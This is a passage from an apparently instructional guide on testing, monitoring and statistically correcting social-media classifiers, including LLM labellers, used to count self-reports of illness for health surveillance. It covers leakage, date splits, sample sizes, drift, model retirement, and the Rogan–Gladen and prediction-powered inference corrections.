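The same approach can work for self-reports. Suppose a fine-tuned classifier processes a million posts and gives 50,000 of them a probability between 10% and 90% of being self-reports. The team sends only those to the LLM, which cuts the LLM's cost by 95%, and people read the posts on which the two disagree. But the classifier can be confidently wrong, as it may be about a positive antibody test, and those posts never reach the LLM. People should also read a random sample of the posts the classifier was sure about.

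## Testing a classifier before use and refining it afterwards

Whichever method a team chooses, it has to find out how often the classifier is wrong before anyone relies on its counts. A workable plan is:

1. Set aside test posts before anyone trains a model or writes a prompt.
2. Choose test posts that are newer than the training posts.
3. Calculate how many posts people must label to get a useful answer.
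4. Report precision and recall for each category, language, platform and group, with confidence intervals.
5. Check some posts that the keyword search did not collect.

After that, the team has to keep testing, because language, platforms and models all change.

### Keeping the test posts untouched

Leakage means that information about the test posts reaches the classifier, or the people building it, before the test. It makes the classifier look better than it is.

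Copied posts often inflate a classifier's test score. When a team divides its labelled posts at random, the same text can end up in both the training set and the test set. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination*, found pairs of tweets that became identical after replacing links and user names with placeholders. A classifier trained on one tweet of such a pair will almost certainly label the other correctly. A team should therefore remove near-copies before dividing the posts, and keep all of an author's posts in the same set because people repeat their own phrases.

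An LLM with written instructions has no training posts, but leakage can still happen through the prompt. If a developer reads the LLM's mistakes, rewrites the prompt and scores it again on the same posts, the prompt gradually comes to fit those posts. Even choosing the best of several finished prompts inflates the score, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 test posts, chance alone moves each measured accuracy up or down by about three percentage points, and the best of the ten will average about 84%. (The inflation is smaller if the prompts fail on the same posts, as they often do.)

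The guide recommends dividing the labelled posts into three parts. Developers use 10–20% to try out prompts and read the errors, 40–60% to choose between the finished prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for one final test. They should not edit the prompt after seeing the results from the second part. When a category is rare, the final test can contain too few examples of it. With 1,500 labelled posts, 10% of them self-reports, a final test on 30% would contain only 45 self-reports.

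*Overview of the 9th Social Media Mining for Health Applications (#SMM4H)* (Xu, Lopez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers of one task that year withheld the test labels. They also mixed 600 decoy posts with the 600 real test posts so that teams could not easily label them by hand. An agency buying a classifier can similarly send the seller only the posts and keep the labels.

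### Splitting by date

A classifier in use always works on posts newer than the ones it learned from, so the posts used to test it should also be newer. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, training on the oldest 70% of the tweets, tuning on the next 10% and testing on the latest 20%. They then repeated the experiment with random splits. The table shows the F1 scores on their three English datasets.

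| Dates of the tweets | Model | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2020 | BERT | 0.792 | 0.633 |
| Nov–Dec 2020 | COVID-Twitter-BERT | 0.853 | 0.745 |
| Jan 2020–Mar 2021 | BERT | 0.435 | 0.411 |
| Jan 2020–Mar 2021 | COVID-Twitter-BERT | 0.693 | 0.676 |
| Nov 2020–Apr 2022 | BERT | 0.544 | 0.525 |
| Nov 2020–Apr 2022 | COVID-Twitter-BERT | 0.672 | 0.677 |

The biggest drop was in the dataset that covered the shortest period, the weeks around the first vaccine approvals, so a short project can need a date split as much as a long one. But changing language may not explain the whole drop. Unlike the date splits, the random splits kept the same proportion of each attitude in every part. BERT's accuracy on this dataset fell by only five points while its F1 score fell by 16, which suggests that its performance fell most on the less common attitudes.

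*The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (2021) compared classifiers that differed only in the dates of their training posts. Training on earlier posts alone lowered the F1 score by 4.1 to 6.5 points on three sets of crisis tweets. If a developer reports only a score from a random split, the classifier will probably score several points lower in practice.

### Results for each category, language, platform and group

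An overall score can hide poor results on one category, as it did with neutral posts about vaccines, or on anything new. In one SMM4H task from 2024, teams had to find side effects in tweets and match each one to a standard medical term. The organisers made sure that 22% of the side effects in the test set were absent from the data they gave the teams. Their own system had an F1 score of 0.439 overall but 0.323 on these unseen side effects. One team's system scored 0.295 overall and zero on the unseen ones, so it would have been useless for discovering new drug reactions, which is the main reason to search social media for side effects.

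Results should also be reported separately for each platform. In another task, teams identified posts that state the user's age, and the winning system's F1 score was 0.970. The test set combined 2,200 tweets with 6,000 Reddit posts, and about four-fifths of the posts that stated an age were from Reddit. A system could therefore have done badly on tweets and still had a high overall score.

Results by age or ethnic group are harder to obtain because most posts don't include the writer's age or ethnicity. A team can at least compare regions, or use accounts whose profiles state an age. If recall is 0.9 for adults and 0.6 for teenagers, an outbreak among teenagers will look a third smaller than an equal one among adults.

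### How many posts to label

The number depends on the expected precision or recall, p, and on the margin of error the team will accept, m. For a 95% confidence interval:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a precision of about 0.90 and a margin of three percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 flagged posts.

| Expected precision or recall | Within 3 points | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
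|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 384 | 138 | 35 |
| 0.80 | 683 | 246 | 61 |
| 0.70 | 896 | 323 | 81 |

For precision, the numbers in the table are counts of flagged posts, which are easy to collect. Klein and colleagues labelled 1,500 flagged posts for their later check, so their precision of 0.97 up to 15 months on is accurate to within about one percentage point. For recall, the numbers are counts of true reports, which people have to find first. If 1% of posts are true reports, 10,000 random posts will contain about 100, enough to estimate a recall of 0.90 only to within six points. Estimating it to within three points would take 38,400 posts, which would cost about $4,600 to label at 12 cents per post, the price of three crowd workers' labels in the earlier cost example.

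Each language, platform or group needs its own sample of this size. The formula also assumes the posts are independent. If 40 of the 384 flagged posts are copies of one joke, the team has effectively tested far fewer than 384 independent posts. For small samples, or for proportions close to 0 or 1, statisticians prefer the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate.

### Stratified sampling

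Labelling random posts wastes effort when nearly all of them are irrelevant. Stratified sampling divides the posts into groups and takes a separate random sample from each. A classifier's predicted probabilities are a convenient way to form the groups.

| Probability of being a self-report | Posts | Labelled | Self-reports found | Estimated self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more (flagged) | 10,000 | 400 | 360 | 9,000 |
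| 5% to 50% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 900 |
| Under 5% | 970,000 | 2,600 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 9,000 / 9,900, or 91%. But the 970,000 posts could still contain self-reports, even though there were none among the 2,600 read. By a common rule of thumb, the upper 95% limit on the rate of self-reports is three divided by the number of posts read, or about 0.12% here. That would mean about 1,100 missed self-reports, so recall could be as low as 82%. A random sample of 10,000 posts would have given a range for recall of roughly 84% to 96%. The stratified sample therefore provides nearly as much certainty with 40% of the work.

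The team has to weight the results, because each labelled post in the bottom group represents 373 posts and each one in the top group represents 25. Without weights, the team would estimate from the table that 10% of posts are self-reports, when the real figure is about 1%. *Agile Modeling* (2023) grouped images by classifier score in the same way but left out the weights. Omitting them is acceptable for ranking classifiers, but not for estimating recall.

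*Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) advises labelling more items from groups in which the answers vary more. For health posts, these are usually the posts the classifier is unsure about. In *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016), stratified sampling reduced the variance of accuracy estimates by over 65% in some cases. It helped less with less accurate classifiers, and with badly chosen groups it could be worse than random sampling.

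### Posts the keyword search missed

A team normally measures recall on the posts that its keyword search collected. This leaves out every true report that the search missed, such as "burning up, can't leave the sofa", so a recall of 0.90 may greatly overstate the recall of the whole system.

*Garbage in, Garbage Out* (Kim, Huang and Emery, 2016) measured how much a search can miss. A filter for e-cigarettes selected 82,205 of nearly 4 million tweets from October 2012 that contained broad words about tobacco. People read 4,373 of the selected tweets and found 95.5% relevant. They also read 6,305 of the rejected tweets and found 20 about e-cigarettes.

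The twenty missed tweets were 0.32% of the sample. Applied to the 3.87 million tweets the filter had left behind, that rate implies about 12,300 missed tweets, compared with about 78,500 found, so the filter's recall was 86% (95% confidence interval 81% to 92%). If a classifier then identifies 90% of the relevant posts it receives, the whole system finds 0.86 × 0.90, or 77%, of all relevant posts.

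This estimate is fragile because it depends on so few tweets. If the labellers had wrongly marked ten of the 20 as relevant, the filter's recall would be 93%. Kim and colleagues got the same figure from a statistical model that allowed for labelling errors in both directions. A second person should therefore check every post outside the filter that is labelled relevant.

Kim and colleagues also estimated the filter's recall as if they had saved only the tweets it selected. The estimate, which had to rely on prior assumptions about recall, was 75%, with a 95% credible interval from 50% to 98%. A team that saves only the selected tweets therefore can't tell whether its filter missed almost none of the relevant tweets or about half of them.

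There are several ways to sample outside a filter:

- **Use a broader search for the same dates**, as Kim and colleagues did. This still misses posts that contain none of the broader words.
- **Sample the whole platform without keywords.** This is the fairest test, but Kim and colleagues warn that it takes an impractical amount of reading when the filter selects only about one post in 800. Sorting the sample by classifier score first makes it more manageable.
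- **Read other posts by people who are known to be ill.** Someone who tweets "I have flu" on Monday may write "still can't get out of bed" on Tuesday. This is a cheap way to find new search words, but it can't provide a fair estimate of recall, because everyone in the sample has already used a keyword.

Filters also go out of date. Kim and colleagues expected their 2012 filter to work poorly by 2015, since new brands and slang had appeared. They had dropped any keyword that returned fewer than ten tweets a month or whose tweets were irrelevant more than 70% of the time. *Methods for Coding Tobacco-Related Twitter Data*, a review of 27 studies, found only four that described discarding unhelpful keywords.

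### Drift in language and users

Drift is change over time in language, users or platform that alters a classifier's error rates. Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, studied drift in English tweets about vaccines from July 2017 to October 2020. They took 400 labelled tweets for training and 150 for testing from each of 13 periods of 90 days. They trained each classifier on about a year of tweets and tested it on every later period.

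The F1 scores of the oldest classifiers eventually fell by about 20% of their starting value, and most of the decline happened within ten months. Scores recovered in autumn 2019, then dropped abruptly in early 2020 as the pandemic began. Anti-vaccine tweets changed the most, so the classifiers got worse at recognising the attitude that probably worried health agencies most.

Failing to retrain the classifier seriously affected the measured trend in attitudes to vaccines. Müller and Salathé compared a classifier frozen in August 2018 with versions they retrained every 90 days, scoring attitudes from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). With FastText, a simple type of classifier, the retrained versions showed support for vaccines falling from mid-2019, while the frozen one showed no fall. By the end, the gap was 0.3 points. With BERT, the frozen version showed the first drop but later diverged from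 the retrained versions, by less than with FastText.

The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the classifiers were mediocre (F1 scores were around 0.5 for FastText) and the labellers often disagreed (kappa 0.30). But the team could have detected a gap of 0.3 without any classifier, because the 550 labelled tweets from each period are enough to estimate the average attitude to within about 0.06. A regular sample of labelled posts is therefore useful both for testing a classifier and as a backup to it.

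Performance drifts less on some tasks. Klein and colleagues found in a later check that precision had hardly changed, perhaps because people kept writing "tested positive" throughout the pandemic. They could not check recall, which may have fallen.

Changes in who uses a platform can also distort a count. If many young adults leave, the number of self-reports may fall because the remaining users post less about their health. A classifier trained mostly on young adults' posts may make more mistakes on other users' posts.

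Bots and AI-written posts can add false reports of illness without lowering a classifier's measured precision. If an automated account posts "Day two of flu and I'm miserable," human labellers and a good classifier would both call it a self-report, even though nobody is ill. Better labelling of the text can't solve this, so the team has to check the accounts behind a sample of flagged posts, including their age, how often they post and whether other accounts post nearly the same text. A well-run AI account may still pass as a person, so a sudden rise in flagged posts that comes mainly from new accounts is suspect even if each post looks genuine.

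### Changes in platform access

X ended free access for researchers in 2023. In February 2026, it moved most remaining free users to a system in which they pay for each post they read, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). It kept free access for "for-good public utility apps", which may or may not include a health agency's project. X lists a price of $0.005 per post and limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000. Larger projects need an Enterprise plan. Testing a classifier is affordable under this system, since 4,000 posts cost $20, but continuously monitoring posts that contain common words may not be.

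Researchers' access to X's data in the European Union may soon change too. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to data (Bekavac and Palmieri, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026). In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this and gave the company six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026).

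Any of these changes can alter a count. If a team drops "fever" from its search to save money, it will find fewer self-reports the next day. It should run the old and new searches side by side for a few weeks to measure the difference. Moving to another platform is a bigger change. Osgood's *Social Media-Based Respiratory Disease Surveillance* describes a Canadian laboratory that collected hundreds of millions of tweets between 2016 and 2022 to track respiratory disease and is now trying to switch platforms. A team that switches needs a new test set and probably new training posts, and it should not join the counts from the two platforms into one curve.

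### When the provider changes the model

A team that uses a company's LLM also depends on that company's schedule for retiring models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific LLMs in biomedical abstracts. In 42% of cases, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026, after which no one could exactly repeat the comparison by Guo and colleagues.

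Companies can retire a model at short notice. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice when it retired its Claude 3 models, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026). A team that tests every three months might therefore have no test planned between the announcement and the shutdown. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), ten of the 15 models in an experiment were no longer available about two months after the measurements.

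A model can also change while keeping its name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that "GPT-4o" has referred to three dated versions, and that the provider can change which one customers get by default. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that gave GPT models the same materials science task for 18 months. Performance shifted substantially within a day after one update in November 2024. A similar shift in a health classifier could be mistaken for the start or end of an outbreak.

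The team should request a specific dated version of the model and record it with every result. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that only 14% of papers' mentions of closed models, which users can't download, included an exact version. A downloaded model stays the same, but it can still become outdated as people's language changes.

After any change to the model, prompt, filter or labelling rule, the team should run the new version on at least the past year of data and recalculate the baseline and any alarm threshold. Suppose 10% of posts are self-reports all year, and the old classifier flags 12.5% while the new one flags 10.5%. If the team switches in October without recalculating the earlier figures, illness will appear to fall by 16% that month.

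This is only possible if the platform's rules allow the team to store posts and it has done so. Downloading a million posts from X again would cost $5,000, and posts that users had since deleted would be missing. If the team can't store posts, it should run both versions on the same new posts for several weeks before switching.

### A schedule of checks

For a classifier that starts with a precision of about 0.90, a reasonable schedule might be:

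| When | Check | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Run the same 200 labelled posts through the classifier | A change in the model or software |
| Every week | Count the posts collected, the share flagged, near-copies and new accounts | Changed access, bots |
| Every three months | Label 400 new flagged posts and a stratified sample of the others | Drift in language or users |
| Every six months | Label posts from outside the keyword filter | New slang, outdated keywords |
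| After a major event or any change to the system | Label an extra sample; after a change, also rerun past data | Sudden drift, breaks in the trend |

The labels and wording of the 200 old posts never change, so a worse result on them must come from the software. If the classifier still does well on the old posts but badly on new ones, language or users have probably changed. The extra samples matter because drift can be sudden. Without them, a team in early 2020 might have waited up to three months for its next regular test.

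The team should decide in advance which results will lead to repairs, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards. One sensible rule is to act when the 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the starting value. For example, if precision started at 0.90, a later precision of 0.86 on 400 posts would meet this rule, because its interval is about 0.83 to 0.89. But a team that checks both precision and recall four times a year has about an 18% chance of getting at least one such result by chance, even if the classifier has not got worse, so it should label a second sample before rebuilding anything.

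A team should stop using a classifier if its precision or recall is still below the minimum for its purpose after two attempts to fix it, or if the team can no longer get new posts to test it on. While trying to fix the classifier, the team should suspend automatic alarms and mark recent figures as unreliable.

### Refining the classifier

To refine a classifier, the team sorts its errors by type, fixes the most common type in a way that suits the cause, and tests the new version on new posts. The team then repeats these steps.

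| What the team finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| Labellers disagree about the same posts | The labelling rule, followed by relabelling |
| True reports never reach the classifier | The keyword filter |
| The classifier misses a type of post that was rare in training | The training examples |
| The LLM applies a broader or narrower definition than the guide | The prompt |
| Even people can't classify the post from its text | Supply the earlier posts, or use "unclear" |

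Changing the prompt can greatly affect how well an LLM classifies posts, at least those that developers used to improve the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* gives an example from education in which an LLM rated how specific students' goals were on a scale from 0 to 2. Its scores were one point higher than the experts' on seven of ten conversations and matched them on the rest. Its explanations cited goals being "measurable" and "actionable", which the experts were not rating. Revising the prompt raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, from 0.222 to 0.894. But the revised prompt was tested on only ten conversations and had been tailored to them, so this doesn't show how well it would work on new ones.

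New training examples produced a more convincing result in the 2024 SMM4H task on side effects. The winning team had LLMs rewrite the training tweets and invent new ones that described side effects in more varied ways. It then trained several smaller models on the original and invented tweets. The team's system scored an F1 of 0.494 on unseen side effects, compared with 0.323 for the organisers' system. The test labels were hidden, so the team could not have adjusted its system to them. But it also combined several models, so the extra tweets may account for only part of the improvement.

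Further training on relevant text can make a classifier more resistant to drift, but more specialised training is not always better. In the vaccine experiment by Mu and colleagues, COVID-Twitter-BERT lost 10.8 points on the dataset from late 2020, while standard BERT lost 15.9. A third model, which had received still more training on tweets about vaccines, lost 14.7.

Few teams seem to have published cases in which they sorted their classifier's errors, fixed one type and then retested on new health posts. One reason may be that fixing one type of error often improves performance too little to measure. For example, Klein and colleagues' COVID-19 diagnosis classifier missed 11 tweets about hospital stays. If extra training examples had corrected eight of these, recall would have risen by about two percentage points. The test set contained about 350 self-reports, so the margin of error for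 recall was about three points.

The team can test a refined classifier in two ways. It can collect 100 new posts of the problem type, such as hospital stays, and check whether the classifier now recognises more of them. It can also run the old and new versions on the same general test posts and look only at those on which they disagree. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split as uneven as 40 correct for the new version and 20 for the old would occur only about 1% of the time. The general test is necessary even if the specific one goes well, because training a classifier to accept hospital stories may also make it accept more stories about other people's relatives.

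Once developers have read the errors in a test set, they can no longer use it for a fair test. The quarterly samples solve this problem because the team tests the classifier on each new sample before reading the errors and adding the posts to the training set. The team can usually keep the older training posts as well. Müller and Salathé cite research on predicting hashtags in which training on all past posts worked better than training on only the recent ones.

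## How classification errors distort counts, and how to correct them

When self-reports are rare, a classifier's errors usually make the count too high, and a change in the error rates can look like a change in illness. A team that knows the error rates can correct the count, but an outdated correction can mislead more than no correction.

### Why the count is usually too high

Suppose a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 processes 100,000 posts in a week, of which 2,000 are self-reports. It flags 1,800 of the self-reports. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000 posts, or 4,900. The total is 6,700 flagged posts, more than three times the number of self-reports, and the precision is only 27%.

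The same calculation works for any classifier. Let T be the true share of self-reports, A the apparent share, R the recall and S the specificity:

A = R × T + (1 − S) × (1 − T)

Here that is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067. The first term is the share of posts correctly flagged as self-reports, and the second is the share flagged wrongly. When T is small, 1 − T is close to 1, so the second term is nearly the full false positive rate. In this example, halving the misses would raise the number of flagged posts from 6,700 to 6,800, while halving the false positives would reduce it to 4,250.

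False positives distort counts more when the category is rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about half of the flagged content is flagged wrongly.

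A count is right only if the false positives equal the misses, which means that precision equals recall. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) gives this condition for counts of social media messages. The classifier in the example meets it when a third of all posts are self-reports. It counts too many when the share is lower and too few when it is higher.

### Constant errors shrink a trend

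Now suppose illness doubles and there are 4,000 self-reports the next week. The classifier flags 3,600 of them and 4,800 other posts, or 8,400 in total. The count has risen by only 25%, although self-reports have doubled.

If error rates are constant, the apparent share changes by R + S − 1 times the change in the true share. Here that factor is 0.85, so a rise of 2 percentage points in the true share appears as a rise of 1.7. The apparent percentage increase is much smaller than the true one because the starting count already included 4,900 false positives. Still, the count rises when illness rises and peaks in the same week, which is enough for many purposes.

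*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives an example from recordings of city council meetings. Its classifier recognised 77.7% of the speakers who were members of the public and mistook 5.9% of officials for members of the public. The public's measured share differed by 14.9 percentage points between the periods before and after COVID-19. Dividing by 0.777 − 0.059 gives the corrected difference, 20.7 points. This correction is right only if the classifier's error rates were the same in both periods.

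If the classifier's error rates change, the count can rise even when illness hasn't. A fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.933 would add as many flagged posts as the doubling of illness did. Changes in recall affect the count far less when reports are rare. A fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.80 would reduce the number of flagged posts from 6,700 to 6,500.

### A news story that looks like an outbreak

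Suppose instead that illness stays the same, but a well-known actor is hospitalized with flu. People share the headlines, quote the actor and joke about their own sniffles. The 100,000 posts still include 2,000 self-reports, and recall is still 0.90, but specificity falls to 0.90. The classifier now flags 1,800 self-reports and 9,800 other posts. The total of 11,600 is 73% higher than in the ordinary week, although the number of people who are ill has not changed.

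A classifier's overall false positive rate can change even if it treats each kind of post the same way as before. Suppose it wrongly flags 4% of ordinary posts and 20% of posts about illness in the news. The overall rate is 5% if news posts make up one-sixteenth of the posts that aren't self-reports, and 10% if they make up three-eighths. A team that only reruns its old test posts will not notice the change. Media coverage is also a common explanation for some of the errors of Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches.

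False positives inflate the count of a rare category, so Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect until someone has checked it. They have the LLM label the same items again, and they ask experts to review the positives that most affect the estimate. A health agency could do the same before announcing an outbreak.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for T gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

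T = (A + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

The numerator subtracts the share of posts that would be flagged if none were self-reports, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder. For the ordinary week, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, the true share. If R + S equals 1, the classifier flags self-reports and other posts equally often, and no correction is possible. R and S come from labelled test posts, or from latent class analysis if the reference labels are doubtful.

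| | Ordinary week | News week |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Apparent share | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 0.95 | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 0.90 | −4.1% | 2.0% |

A team that kept using the old specificity in the news week would get a corrected share of 7.8%. That is closer to the truth than the raw 11.6%, but it makes the estimated trend much less accurate. The raw count rose by 73%, while the corrected share appears to have almost quadrupled. The correction removed most of the ordinary week's false positives, so the news week's additional false positives are large relative to the small number of posts that remains.

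The impossible −4.1% comes from using the news week's specificity in an ordinary week. The correction gives a negative result whenever the apparent share is below 1 − S. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers made similar points, set such results to zero. In surveillance, it is better to investigate a negative share before setting it to zero. It may be due to chance, but it may also mean that the assumed specificity is wrong, which a zero would hide.

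The correction also can't recover missed cases if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM that checked the work of AI agents and flagged no defects in a batch where people found 23. The formula gives zero or less for that batch, whatever the LLM's recall.

Not every count needs correcting. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest normally report the uncorrected share, and correct it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share or the bias is nearly as large as the smallest change they want to detect. In the example's ordinary week, the false positive rate is three-quarters of the measured share. To keep the false positive rate within a tenth of the measured share when the true share is 2%, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

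### How uncertain the corrected figure is

A team only has estimates of recall and specificity, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected share. If V stands for the square of a standard error, then approximately:

V(T) = [V(A) + T² × V(R) + (1 − T)² × V(S)] / (R + S − 1)²

For a simple random sample, the variance V of each rate is rate × (1 − rate) / number of posts. With T at 0.02, the formula multiplies V(R) by 0.0004 and V(S) by 0.96, so a given variance in specificity contributes about 2,400 times as much as the same variance in recall. The table shows the result for the ordinary week, assuming the team measured recall on 200 self-reports.

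| Other posts labelled to measure specificity | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 400 | Below zero to 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.9% to 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% to 2.5% |

An interval that ignores classification errors would be 6.5% to 6.9%, far from the true 2%, and collecting more posts would only narrow it further. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), a study of 17.7 million tweets, the estimates have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points after accounting for the classifier's errors. Resampling the tweets and treating the classifier's labels as correct would have given a margin of 0.02 points.

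Even the wider intervals do not account for disagreement between labellers or the choice of search keywords, which *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) treats as further sources of uncertainty.

Labelling 400 new posts from the news week that aren't self-reports would show that specificity had fallen, since the estimate would be 0.90 ± 0.03. But the corrected share would be 2% ± 3.6 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful because the team still couldn't rule out a real outbreak.

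It would learn much more by labelling 400 of the flagged posts. The share of posts that are correctly flagged equals both A × precision and T × R, so:

T = A × precision / R

In the news week, about 62 of the 400 would be self-reports, a precision of 15.5%. The estimated share of self-reports among all posts is then 0.116 × 0.155 / 0.90 = 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.5%. The team no longer needs to know the specificity, but it must assume that recall has not changed, which is risky if people have started to describe their illness differently.

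### Correcting with a random sample of labels

A more general solution is to have people label a random sample of the posts being counted and use it to measure how far the classifier's count is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a method that also works for medians and regressions. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates a share like this:

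true share ≈ apparent share in the unlabelled posts − (apparent share in the labelled posts − true share in the labelled posts)

Suppose the team labels 2,000 random posts from the news week by hand and finds 40 self-reports (2.0%), while the classifier flags 232 (11.6%). The classifier's share is therefore 9.6 points too high. It also flags 11.6% of the remaining posts, and subtracting 9.6 points gives an estimated true share of 2.0%. In a real sample, these figures would vary by chance.

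PPI makes no assumptions about the classifier's accuracy or the kinds of errors it makes, but the basic version assumes that the labelled and unlabelled posts come from the same population. Labels from an ordinary week would therefore mislead the team about the news week as much as the old specificity did. The classifier must also be independent of the labelled posts, so the team can't reuse the posts it trained the classifier on. Finally, PPI treats the human labels as correct.

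A poor classifier can make the PPI estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. As a rough rule, plain PPI helps only if the classifier makes fewer errors than there are true self-reports. In the ordinary week, the classifier makes 5,100 errors and there are only 2,000 self-reports, so the team would do better to ignore it and use the share of self-reports that people found in the sample.

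A tuned version of PPI avoids this by giving the classifier a weight. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the right weight guarantees an estimate at least as precise as the one from human labels alone. The best weight for the ordinary week is about 0.26. The team has to estimate the weight from the labelled posts, so the guarantee is less reliable when there are few of them.

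### Choosing which posts people label

Stratified sampling also works here. People can label more of the flagged posts, as long as the team records how likely each post was to be chosen. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a method for this called design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, each post gets a corrected label:

corrected label = machine label + (human label − machine label) / probability that people label the post

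The second part applies only to posts that people labeled. If people label one in ten flagged posts, a post that the classifier flagged (1) and a person rejected (0) gets a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. This cancels nine similar flagged posts that nobody checked, which each still count as 1. If people label one in a hundred unflagged posts, each missed self-report they find counts as 100.

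The average of the corrected labels is the estimated share. Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether self-reports are more common in cities. The full method replaces the raw machine label with a prediction of the human label, which makes the estimate more precise. The method works however the classifier is biased, but the team must know each post's probability of being chosen for human labelling, and that probability must be above zero. If nobody labels any Spanish posts, the method can't correct the classifier's errors in Spanish.

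Dobi and colleagues use the same principle to choose which content an LLM labels. They sample risky-looking items more often, then give those items less weight in the estimate. This raised the share of rule-breaking items in their samples 6- to 11-fold. In a simulation, favoring risky-looking items too strongly made the interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate setting did, because a few items had very large weights. Pinterest keeps the actual shares of rule-breaking content confidential, so outsiders can't check how accurate the estimates are.

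Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples plain PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the classifier is perfect, and that tuned PPI is at least as precise as either. Their formulas give the margins in the first four rows below, each for 2,000 labelled posts out of 100,000, with a true share of 2% and a recall of 0.90. The last row shows the margin the team would get by labelling 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged posts and weighting the results.

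| Method | Margin of error, specificity 0.95 | Margin of error, specificity 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.61 points | 0.61 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.15 points | 0.27 points |
| Plain PPI | 0.98 points | 0.25 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.54 points | 0.25 points |
| Half the labels on flagged posts | 0.32 points | 0.28 points |

The choice of posts matters more than the choice of correction formula with the weaker classifier. Every correction more than halves the margin of error when the better classifier is used, and tuned PPI is about as precise as human labels on 12,000 random posts would be.

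Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes about which of two chatbots had given the better answer. They used 41 to 49 human labels per comparison and had LLMs judge the rest. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were almost useless. Tuned PPI narrowed them to between 0.27 and 0.30. But the LLMs agreed with people too rarely to improve on the human labels alone, which by the usual formula would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

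### Errors that cancel out

A total can be exactly right even if many of the labels are wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models for detecting hate speech on 500 tweets, 43.0% of which human annotators had labeled hateful. One model, Zephyr, also put the share at 43.0%, but it missed 68 of the hateful tweets (31.6%) and wrongly flagged 68 of the others (23.9%).

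The match depended on the share of hateful tweets in that sample. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label about 28% of tweets as hateful in a collection where the true share was 10%. The match also depended on the prompt, as three other versions gave 36.6%, 40.4% and 47.0%. Current models are much stronger than these, but the arithmetic is the same for any classifier. A team should therefore check precision and recall even if the total matches, particularly if it plans to use the classifier in another season, when the true share will be different.

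Comparisons between groups can also be right by accident. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, counted how often news articles and party manifestos appealed to 19 values, such as security or concern for others. They set the classifier's thresholds so that it used each label as often as people had. The counts gave accurate differences between manifestos and news, but only because two effects of the classifier's errors cancelled out. Its misses and false positives shrank the differences, as errors at constant rates do, but it also made more false positives in whichever type of text used a value more, which widened them again. The effects did not cancel out in comparisons between languages, where the differences shrank by about 40%.

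### One correction for different groups

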